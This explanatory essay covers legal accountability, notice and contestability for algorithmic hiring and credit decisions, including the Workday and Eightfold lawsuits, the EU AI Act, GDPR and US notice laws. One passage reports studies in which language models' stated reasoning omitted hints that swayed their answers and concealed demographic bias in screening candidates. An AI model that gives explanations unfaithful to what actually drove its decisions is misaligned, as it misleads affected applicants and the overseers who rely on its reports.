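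The ruling also limits who counts as an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its product played no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did play a part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, and also the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it doesn't find candidates for employers. The remaining claims were for disparate impact, which means a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

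Private lawsuits now matter more for such claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

### The age-discrimination collective

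US age-discrimination law lets people join a lawsuit as a collective if they are "similarly situated". In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". The standard at this stage is low, and approval means only that possible members receive notice and can choose to join. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period.

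Workday also argued that the collective had no members, because the company doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. She wrote that someone with a "low" result could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a person at the employer made the final decision. The collective excludes people whom the software filtered only by criteria the employer set.

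The complaint links another feature, Workday Assessment Connector, to assessments from pymetrics, the vendor that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI, but they offered no evidence for this at the time. If they are right, an applicant might have to trace her rejection through an employer, a platform and a separate assessment company.

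Lin left several questions for later, including which scores count as a recommendation and whether any disparity comes from Workday's algorithms or its customers' preferences. In July 2025 she added applicants whom employers had assessed with tools from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024.

### The 2026 rulings

In March 2026 Lin confirmed that applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. She dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim and the claims under California law, but the plaintiffs could amend the California claims. For that reason, Bussing thought little had changed (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*).

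The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and most of their claims survived in June. Workday had argued that it could be liable under California law only if its customers were. Lin disagreed and held that an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities on an employer's behalf, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs say that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and Lin found that enough at this stage for state law to apply even to applicants elsewhere. She allowed the disability claim to continue with new allegations that a tool can infer illness from facts such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it. In July she refused Workday an early appeal on the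 age claim, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

A dispute over evidence that May shows that involving several parties in a decision can keep facts from the people who need them. The plaintiffs wanted applicant data, which Workday hosts for its customers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that Workday didn't legally control the data because it had no right to obtain the data from customers on demand. Some outside parties that received subpoenas replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Beeler also refused to order the release of Workday's bias-testing data. Attorney–client privilege protected that data because the company's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*.

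Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies arrange their bias tests this way. The advice may be sound for a defendant, but it lets a company tell applicants that it tests for bias while withholding the results. A company that wants to be accountable needs at least one set of tests whose results it is willing to disclose.

### What is still undecided

Workday denies the claims. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes," it said in a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. It says its technology considers only job qualifications and it tests its products rigorously. Some customers don't use the AI features. The city of Baltimore, for example, uses Workday but told the newspaper it had not adopted AI résumé screening.

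More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a wider class action covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday asked her to refuse and to break up the age collective. Workday argues that each customer sets up the platform differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). If Lin breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually. By mid-November she had not ruled on the collective, and a hearing on the class action is due in March 2027.

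The court has decided that the law can apply to a vendor whose tools take part in selection, but it has not found that Workday's tools did so or that they unlawfully disadvantaged anyone. Mobley's repeated rejections were enough to let the case proceed, but they can't show how other applicants fared or which employers had the features turned on.

Workday's point about customers has some merit, because two employers can use the same feature very differently if one reads every application and the other looks only at strong matches. That difference affects how much each party contributed to a decision. But the vendor must still explain how the feature produces a "low" result, which the employer can't do because it didn't design the feature. The employer also remains responsible for discrimination in functions it has delegated, even when the vendor is liable.

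### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act (2024) assigns duties by role before anything goes wrong. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or determine eligibility for essential public benefits generally count as high-risk.

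The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document its design and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before release. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it. A deployer that controls the input data must also check that the data suit the system's purpose. An employer that uses a vendor's tool as intended is a deployer, and the vendor can't avoid its duties by blaming the employer's settings.

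These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The roles are less obvious when an agent builds the system inside the firm that will use it. The agent can't be the provider, because a provider has to be a person or an organisation. The company that sells the agent probably isn't the provider either if it offers a general coding tool and never learns that a customer used it for hiring. The firm had the system developed and put it into service for its own use, so on the most natural reading it is both provider and deployer. Another rule in the Act supports this reading, since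 anyone who turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of the resulting system. No court has tested this reading, because the duties don't yet apply.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers a simple function written by an agent. The preamble excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people, so the Act would not cover a points table that the recruitment manager wrote herself. If an agent wrote the same table, that exclusion might not apply, because people did not define all the rules. A firm could still argue that the table is outside the Act because it only adds up points and infers nothing. It would be unwise to rely on this argument, since the table would affect applicants in the same way as a fitted model.

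If the natural reading of the Act is right, a manager who types a request into an agent can make her employer a provider without anyone noticing. The firm must then produce a risk assessment and technical documentation, which it may not have the staff to do. Assigning these duties to a definite party is an advantage over waiting for a lawsuit, but it doesn't ensure that the party can carry them out. The Act also provides for fines but not damages, so a rejected applicant who wants compensation has to use other law, such as national discrimination law.

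### Assigning the duties in the two-job example

In the two-job example, the firm as a whole must answer to applicants, but "the firm" is too vague when someone asks why the cut-off for Job 1 was set at that level. The table assigns each design choice to particular posts, and the firm would add the name of the person in each post.

| Design choice | Who must explain it | Who can change it | Who bears the cost of errors |
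|---|---|---|---|
| Class of procedures | Analyst who runs the agent | Head of recruitment | Recruitment department |
| Metric | Analyst | Head of recruitment | Recruitment department |
| Data | Analyst | Head of personnel records | Recruitment department |
| Labels | Manager of the job concerned | Head of recruitment | That manager's department |
| Features | Analyst | Head of recruitment | Recruitment department |
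| Threshold | Manager of the job concerned | Head of recruitment | That manager's department |
| Written instructions | Head of recruitment | Head of recruitment | Recruitment department |
| Underlying AI model | Agent's supplier | Head of purchasing | Supplier if the contract says so, otherwise the purchasing department |

The last column shows who in the firm or its supply chain ultimately pays. An applicant should always be able to claim from the firm, which can then recover the money from whoever is listed. She has no contract with the supplier and shouldn't have to work out whose error it was. Charging the hiring department for a badly chosen threshold gives its manager a reason to think about the good candidates who are screened out before the manager sees them.

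The supplier will explain the model or pay for its faults only if the firm has arranged this in advance. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, lawyers discussing the June ruling in Mobley advise employers to check their contracts for warranties, audit rights and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). The firm should also require bias-test results that it is free to disclose. If the supplier refuses, the head of purchasing has to explain why the firm chose that model anyway.

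A junior analyst could become the person everybody blames, so she should have the power to stop the function going into service and enough time to test it. Having to explain a choice also doesn't make her liable for it or mean that she did anything wrong. Sharing the duty among a committee would protect her better, but it would bring back the problem of many hands.

Some choices will turn out to have been made by the agent rather than by a person. Suppose a rejected applicant from group B asks about Job 1, where her group's impact ratio is 0.76, and the analyst finds that the agent added a feature for the time since the last job ended. Telling the applicant that the agent added the feature explains where it came from but doesn't justify using it. The analyst accepted the function, so she must explain how the feature relates to the job. If she can't, the head of recruitment removes it and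 the analyst reruns the old applications. At group A's selection rate, 250 applicants from group B would have advanced for Job 1 instead of 190. If removing the feature closes that gap, the recruitment department pays to reconsider the applicants who missed an interview because of the feature.

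## Giving people notice and reasons

In the two-job example, the analyst only finds the feature that measures time since the last job ended because a rejected applicant asked about Job 1. Most applicants won't ask unless the firm tells them a program scored them.

| When | What the applicant needs to know |
|---|---|
| Before she applies | That a program will score her, which facts it uses, what a low score leads to, and which firm is responsible |
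| With the rejection | How the score contributed, whether a person reviewed it, the reasons in her case, and how and by when to object |
| If she asks | The data held about her, her score, and which version of the procedure produced it |

Early notice matters because some problems are easier to fix before a decision than after it. An applicant whose disability slows her down in a timed game can ask for a different test. The data in the notice should also be specific. She can spot a wrong date if the notice gives "last job ended: March 2025", but not if it only lists "employment history".

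Few applicants have a legal right to all of this. Some laws cover only fully automated decisions, while others apply however the decision was made.

### GDPR Articles 15 and 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

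The organisation must tell people about such decisions without being asked. Under Article 15, a person can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for her.

Human review can remove these duties. If a recruiter weighs each application and is free to depart from the score, the decision isn't solely automated. The applicant can still get a copy of her data, but she is no longer guaranteed an explanation. Employers therefore have an incentive to add a person who only clicks "confirm".

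In its SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the EU (2023) limited a related way of avoiding Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor assessment. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

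The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked. Judge Lin worried about a similar gap in the Workday case.

A hiring vendor could be in SCHUFA's position if an employer almost never reads applications with a low match score. The ruling doesn't set a threshold for how often recruiters must overrule scores to avoid drawing strongly on them, so an employer that claims to make its own decisions should record how often its recruiters overrule the scores.

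### What counts as an explanation in EU law

In the next case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting".

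The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person affected by an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

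An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The explanation the Court requires is easier to read but harder to verify. However, the Court also requires the company to explain any difference between the result it gave her and the one that led to the refusal.

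A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule exempting trade secrets from disclosure, as Austria's had done.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states then left the change out of a compromise draft. The package still needs agreement with the European Parliament, so the text could change again, but for now the existing Article 22 applies.

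### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* covers some decisions that fall outside rules limited to "solely" automated ones. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system, including those for hiring, credit and public benefits. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant keeps this right when a recruiter is involved, but the employer must then explain what the system's score contributed and what the recruiter did with it. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

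It is unclear whether the right is in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk hiring systems to 2 December 2027. But the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, and the amendment delayed only particular duties and categories of system, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not its chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. However, a system may not legally count as high-risk until the classification rules take effect. Deployers would be wise to answer requests now, because being unable to explain their decisions is a problem under either reading.

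The Act also imposes a separate duty to tell people, even if they don't ask, that a high-risk system is making or helping to make decisions about them. That duty is among those postponed.

### Notice rules in the United States

US law entitles people who are refused credit to much better explanations than people who are refused jobs. Outside the situations in this table, employers generally have no federal duty to tell applicants why they were rejected.

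| Law | What triggers it | What the person gets | Effect of a human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A creditor refuses an application | The specific main reasons, or notice that she may request them | None |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, in hiring | An employer intends to reject someone wholly or partly because of a consumer report | The report and a summary of her rights before the rejection, then a further notice | None |
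| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | A covered business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision, such as hiring or lending | Notice before use and, on request, the logic and the outcome in her case; sometimes a right to opt out | Genuine human involvement takes the decision outside the rules |

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant can't simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards. It has to name the factors that counted against her, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The same requirement applies when the lender uses a machine-designed model, so a lender that can't extract the real reasons from its model shouldn't use it to refuse loans.

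A consumer report, such as a background check, is information about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for hiring and other decisions. An employer must get an applicant's written permission before obtaining one. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that after sending her the report, the employer must wait a reasonable time before rejecting her so that she can point out mistakes. The duty can apply whether a recruiter, a rule engine or a machine-learning model makes the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*.

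California's privacy regulator adopted its rules in 2025, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules define human involvement more carefully than the GDPR does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Someone who confirms 300 rejections in an hour would probably not qualify. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it provides an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, or if it uses the tool only to judge ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

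Colorado went further in 2024 with a law covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, so involving a person in the decision would not by itself have exempted a system. People would have received the main reasons for an adverse decision and the chance to correct their data and appeal. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. A federal judge suspended enforcement in April 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. The legislature then replaced the law with one that has narrower notice duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, so compliance guides written for Colorado employers under the old law may be out of date.

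### The Eightfold lawsuit

Eightfold AI sells software that ranks job applicants for employers including Microsoft and PayPal. In January 2026 two rejected applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in a California court. They say Eightfold gathered data about them beyond what they had submitted, scored candidates from zero to five, and helped employers discard low scorers before anyone read their applications. "They're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues," Kistler said in an interview quoted in Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*.

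The plaintiffs suing Eightfold argue that each score is a consumer report and that the company is a consumer reporting agency, so applicants should have been able to see the reports and dispute errors. Unlike Mobley, the plaintiffs don't have to show that the scores were biased. Damages for a wilful violation range from $100 to $1,000, which could add up for a vendor that scores applicants for many large employers.

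Eightfold denies this. It told Reuters that it uses only information that candidates provide or employers share. "We do not scrape social media and the like," its spokesperson said (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). In April the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it sells software for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it repeated the argument and added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The case is now in federal court in Northern California, and no ruling on the motion had been reported by early October 2026.

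Lawyers disagree about which fact matters most in deciding whether a hiring tool is a reporting agency. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that a tool looks more like one the more it judges a candidate's qualities, rather than just organising facts such as job titles and dates. Eightfold's profiles allegedly describe people as team players or introverts. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* replies that a database company doesn't become a reporting agency just because customers store personal data in its product, and that legislators should settle the question.

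The database comparison seems too generous, because a database doesn't predict how well someone will do a job. But producing a prediction may not be enough to make a company a reporting agency, and the source of the data seems more important. Eightfold says it trained its models on more than a billion professional profiles, but learning general patterns from them is different from compiling a file on Kistler. The comparison with a background check is strong if the company added outside facts about her to what she submitted. The plaintiffs have a harder case if it only scored her application for the employer that received it.

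They also have less official support than they would have had in 2024, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that algorithmic scores used for employment decisions were likely to be consumer reports. The bureau later withdrew the guidance.

Winning would help applicants, but only to a limited extent. An applicant could correct a job title that the system had misread, but it would be harder to show that a score of two out of five was inaccurate, because the score is a prediction. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also doesn't require the employer to explain its decision. The notice it does require must state that the reporting agency didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it.

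### Three explanations for one applicant

Suppose the function for Job 1 awards six points for each year of experience, up to 60 points, and up to 40 points for a skills test. It deducts one point for each month since the applicant's last job ended. Anyone with at least 60 points advances.

An applicant from group B has five years' experience and 32 points on the test, and her last job ended 14 months ago. She scores 30 + 32 − 14 = 48, so the function rejects her. The firm could explain this in three ways:

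| Kind of explanation | What the firm could write to her |
|---|---|
| General logic | "Our program adds points for experience and a skills test and deducts points for time since your last job. Applicants need 60 points." |
| Main factors | "You scored 48. Compared with the average applicant who advanced, you lost 12 points for time since your last job, six for experience and one for the test." |
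| Counterfactual | "You would have advanced if your last job had ended two months ago instead of 14, with everything else the same." |

The system's general logic is the same for everyone, so the firm can publish it before anyone applies. An applicant who reads it can learn about the deduction for being out of work, which she may want to challenge if she was caring for a parent. She can't learn from it whether the deduction affected her result.

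Which factors count as the main ones depends on the comparison. The average applicant who advanced had 36 points for experience and 33 for the test, and lost two for time out of work. Compared with that average, she lost the most points for time out of work. Compared with a perfect score of 100, she lost 30 points for experience and only 14 for time out of work, so experience becomes the main reason. Both statements are accurate, so a firm embarrassed by the deduction for time out of work could choose the second. To prevent this, the firm should choose the comparison in advance and state it.

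The counterfactual is the easiest to act on. If she left her last job two months ago and the program misread the date, she knows at once that the error is why she didn't get the interview. The counterfactual therefore helps her contest the decision, but it is less useful for recourse, since she can't change when her last job ended.

More than one change could have reversed the result. Two more years' experience would also have brought her to 60, while a perfect test result would have left her at 56. If the firm mentioned only experience, it would give her sound career advice but conceal the deduction. It should list every change that would have reversed the result on its own. If the firm takes the top 40 applicants rather than everyone above a fixed mark, those changes depend on who else applied, so it should use the cut-off from that round.

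None of the three explanations justifies deducting points for time out of work. Whether an explanation gives her grounds to overturn the decision is a separate matter.

Employers may worry that applicants will use the reasons they are given to game the system. This is a fair concern when a system screens for career gaps, because applicants can blur the dates on a résumé. It is less serious for a supervised skills test, where the obvious way to score higher is to improve the skill being tested. If explaining a rule would make it useless, the rule may have relied on information the employer should have verified.

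### When nobody knows why the rule is there

If an agent wrote the deduction for long employment gaps, the firm can describe exactly what the rule does without knowing why it is there. A comment in the agent's code isn't enough to establish the reason, so the firm needs its own evidence. It could, for instance, check whether people hired after long gaps performed worse. If it finds no connection, it can't defend the rule, even though it can explain accurately what the rule does.

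Reasons are harder to give in practice when a fitted model has thousands of weights, because a fact may matter only in combination with others, and the factors that best explain one rejection may explain little about the next. The firm can still produce a counterfactual by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model, but it must use the version that rejected her, not a later revision.

A language model that acts as the screener will give reasons for every decision on request, but those reasons are faithful only if they describe what actually affected the decision. The model can produce a plausible explanation that leaves out the fact that decided the outcome.

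In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The hints were artificial, but an unmentioned hint resembles an irrelevant line in a résumé that changes a decision and never appears in the explanation.

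In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked language models to decide which job candidates to interview. When the prompts included realistic details about the company and told the models to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or sex, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer these characteristics from clues such as the college a candidate had attended, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

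Newer models may describe their reasons more faithfully than these did, though in 2026 Sun and colleagues reported a similar mismatch between a model's reasoning and the code it wrote. These experiments show that a reader can't tell from the text alone which stated reasons to trust, but they don't show that stated reasons are usually false.

A language model's explanation of a decision may sound plausible without describing how the decision was made. This is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because EU law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and US credit law requires lenders to disclose the factors they really considered.

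A firm can check a model's stated reason with a paired test, which changes only the fact the reason mentions and compares the results. Suppose a model rejects our applicant and gives her limited experience as the reason. In 50 runs with her real details, it advances her five times. With two more years' experience, it advances her six times, and with an employment gap of two months instead of 14, it advances her 41 times. The gap affected the result much more than her experience did, so the firm should tell her about the gap instead of sending her the model's explanation. It should also tell her that this finding came from repeated tests.

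## Handling a challenge and correcting the decision

An applicant who learns that she was denied an interview because of a 14-month gap can accept the decision and change her circumstances to get a different one in future (recourse), or argue that the decision was wrong (contestation). EU data protection law gives some people a right to contest automated decisions, but it specifies little about what they must show to succeed.

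Recourse depends on things a rejected applicant can change, such as her experience, whereas a challenge often concerns things she can't, such as her sex or a date in her file. Advice about recourse can also go out of date. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that when an organisation updates its model, people who followed advice based on the old one may have wasted their effort. If the firm rejected her by mistake, telling her to gain two more years' experience puts the burden of the firm's error on her.

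### What makes a decision wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines three decisions about the same person. Suppose the firm wants to advance people who would do the job well.

- The normatively correct decision advances her if she would in fact do the job well. Nobody can observe this when the firm decides.
- The epistemically correct decision is the one that the true facts about her support. Let x be those facts, p(x) the true share of people with those facts who would do well, and t the cut-off. This decision advances her if p(x) > t.
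- The actual decision relies on the model's estimate, p̂, and on the facts in her file, x̃. It advances her if p̂(x̃) > t.

The actual decision can therefore be wrong because the model or the file is inaccurate. Even the epistemically correct decision can be wrong about her. If the cut-off is a 60% chance of success and 55% of people like her would succeed, the evidence supports rejecting her, though she may well be one of the 55%.

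Both standards come from the decision-maker's own aims, which helps an applicant negotiating with the firm because she only has to hold it to what it says it wants. The standards don't help her argue that the aim or the cut-off is unfair, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

They rank challenges by how much the challenger can show:

| Level | What she can show | Evidence that can support it |
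|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudged her | Relevant evidence that the system never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The true facts don't support the decision | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar to her | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
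| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone similar to her | A local formula that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only the top two levels give the firm a reason to reverse her decision.

### Why explanations rarely prove a mistake

Common explanation methods reach only the lower two levels. In one demonstration, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records. It rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted him if he had asked for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so the model is making a mistake. But the mistake may be that it would approve the larger loan, and rejecting the smaller one may have been right.

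This happens in a simplified version of one of their examples. Suppose each applicant's true chance of success equals her score and the cut-off is 0.5. A faulty model doubles every score below 0.5 in its estimates. An applicant who scores 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is rejected, while one who scores 0.26 gets 0.52 and advances. The first applicant can point to a nearly identical person whom the model treated better. But the firm should have rejected both, so the wrong decision was to advance the second applicant.

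Two other popular methods have the same limitation. LIME makes small changes to a person's data and fits a simple formula to the model's resulting estimates, which shows whether each fact raises or lowers them. Anchors searches for a few facts that almost guarantee the same decision for similar people. Either method can reveal something that looks absurd, but that intuition may be wrong. A very high income, for example, sometimes goes with irregular earnings and a greater risk of default. Even a correct intuition shows only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases.

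### Three kinds of evidence that can reverse a decision

The applicant for Job 1 needed 60 points but scored 48, after losing 14 for time out of work. Three versions of her case follow.

In the first case, the file is wrong. Her last job ended two months ago, but the program took the year from the wrong line of her résumé. With the right date, she scores 60 and advances. The firm can hardly dispute this without questioning its own function. To find such errors, she needs to see the data the firm used. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let her run the model on a limited number of corrected inputs.

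In the second version, the date is right, but the form left out a full-time placement where she spent most of the 14 months doing the same kind of work. The function has no field for placements. Her score of 48 is correct for the facts the function uses, so she has to argue that it should have used more. Freiesleben and colleagues rely here on the principle that a belief should rest on all the available evidence. They prove that if predictions make the best possible use of each set of facts, adding facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

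A real reviewer won't make the best use of new evidence, and applicants will send only evidence that favours them. The firm has no model that includes placements, so someone has to judge how much this placement matters. A reviewer could start by asking what the deduction was for. If the firm says it was meant to account for fading skills, a recent placement directly addresses that concern.

In the third version, the file is accurate and complete, but the result depended on which function the firm happened to use. Predictive multiplicity means that equally well-supported models give the same person different answers. Suppose the firm repeats the process that produced its function, with the same data and instructions, until it has ten functions equally accurate on held-back records. Four of them accept her and six reject her.

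The correct decision must be one or the other. If the firm should accept her, six of the ten functions are wrong about her, and if it should reject her, four are. At least 40% are therefore wrong either way. In general,

P(a model from this process is wrong about her) ≥ the smaller of the share that accept her and the share that reject her.

This assumes that her data are correct and that the firm has no good reason to prefer the function it used. The firm must also draw the ten functions at random, without looking at her case, or it could pick ten that reject her. Ten is also a small sample. If four of the ten accept her, the share that would accept her among all the functions the process could produce could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

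The 40% is the chance that a function drawn from the process is wrong about her, not the chance that her rejection was wrong. If she was a weak candidate, the six functions that rejected her made no mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the evidence that can justify a reversal, but it seems a stronger reason to review her case than to reverse the decision automatically.

Agreement between the functions wouldn't prove the rejection right either. If supervisors used to mark down people with career gaps, all ten functions may have learned to do the same. The analyst should read the functions as well as count their results. If the four that accept her are the only ones with no deduction for time out of work, that deduction explains the disagreement.

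### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals because they ask only for enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. "If you had been a man, you would have got an interview" gives a rejected applicant that evidence where the employer is not allowed to consider sex. It can do so even if many other changes would also have got her the interview.

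This is compatible with the first paper, which is about what would overturn a decision under the firm's own criteria. A counterfactual about a forbidden attribute supports a different complaint, that the firm is not allowed to base decisions on that attribute, however accurate its predictions are.

To challenge a decision, people often need other facts besides a counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would help him, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered the score and didn't affect his work, which he could do with reports from earlier jobs. For simple errors in the records, they think counterfactuals are inefficient and the organisation should just ask people to check their data.

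The main difficulty is getting the right counterfactual. A model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or male applicants in general, so someone has to test combinations of attributes. With ten forbidden attributes that each take two values, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to send can also pick one that reveals no discrimination.

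Huang and Grote therefore propose that rejected people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information. They admit that this costs money, which removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals as a cheap remedy.

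### Whether too many decisions would be open to challenge

An employer might object that equally good models will always disagree about somebody, so accepting multiplicity as evidence would put every rejection in doubt. The size of this problem depends on how often the models agree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which examines predictions of reoffending, concludes that multiplicity may be much less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, even when many good models exist.

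Suppose all ten functions reject 700 of the 810 people the firm rejected for Job 1. Each of the other 110 is accepted by at least one function, and 35 of them are accepted by at least four. The firm could review those 35 and, if it has time, the other 75. It needs to set the minimum number of acceptances for a review before it sees the names, because that number determines who gets a second look.

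*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) recommends a similar approach in medicine. Referring unstable cases to a person left no measurable disagreement between the models on the remaining cases, but the study didn't test how this affected clinical decisions or patients. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers have rarely tested whether disagreement between models affects the final decisions people make.

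Reviewers also need a rule for cases that stay doubtful. The recidivism paper suggests that institutions could resolve them in the person's favour. This suits a benefits agency, since paying one claimant doesn't stop it paying another. An employer with 40 interview slots can't do it for everyone, because each extra interview takes a slot from another candidate. The claimant also has a stronger case because she has only one agency to apply to, whereas the job applicant can try other employers, unless they use the same system.

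Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training extra models and answering challenges could be a heavy burden. They reply that if an organisation can't support people who want to contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether the organisation should automate those decisions at all.

### Challenging the rule as well as the decision

People can ask the firm to review its decision about one person, or to justify or change the rule it applies to everyone. Either challenge can succeed without the other. Correcting a misread date gets the applicant her interview but leaves the deduction for time out of work in place. If the firm drops the deduction, an applicant with 20 points for experience, 25 for the test and a five-month gap goes from 40 to 45 and still misses the cut-off.

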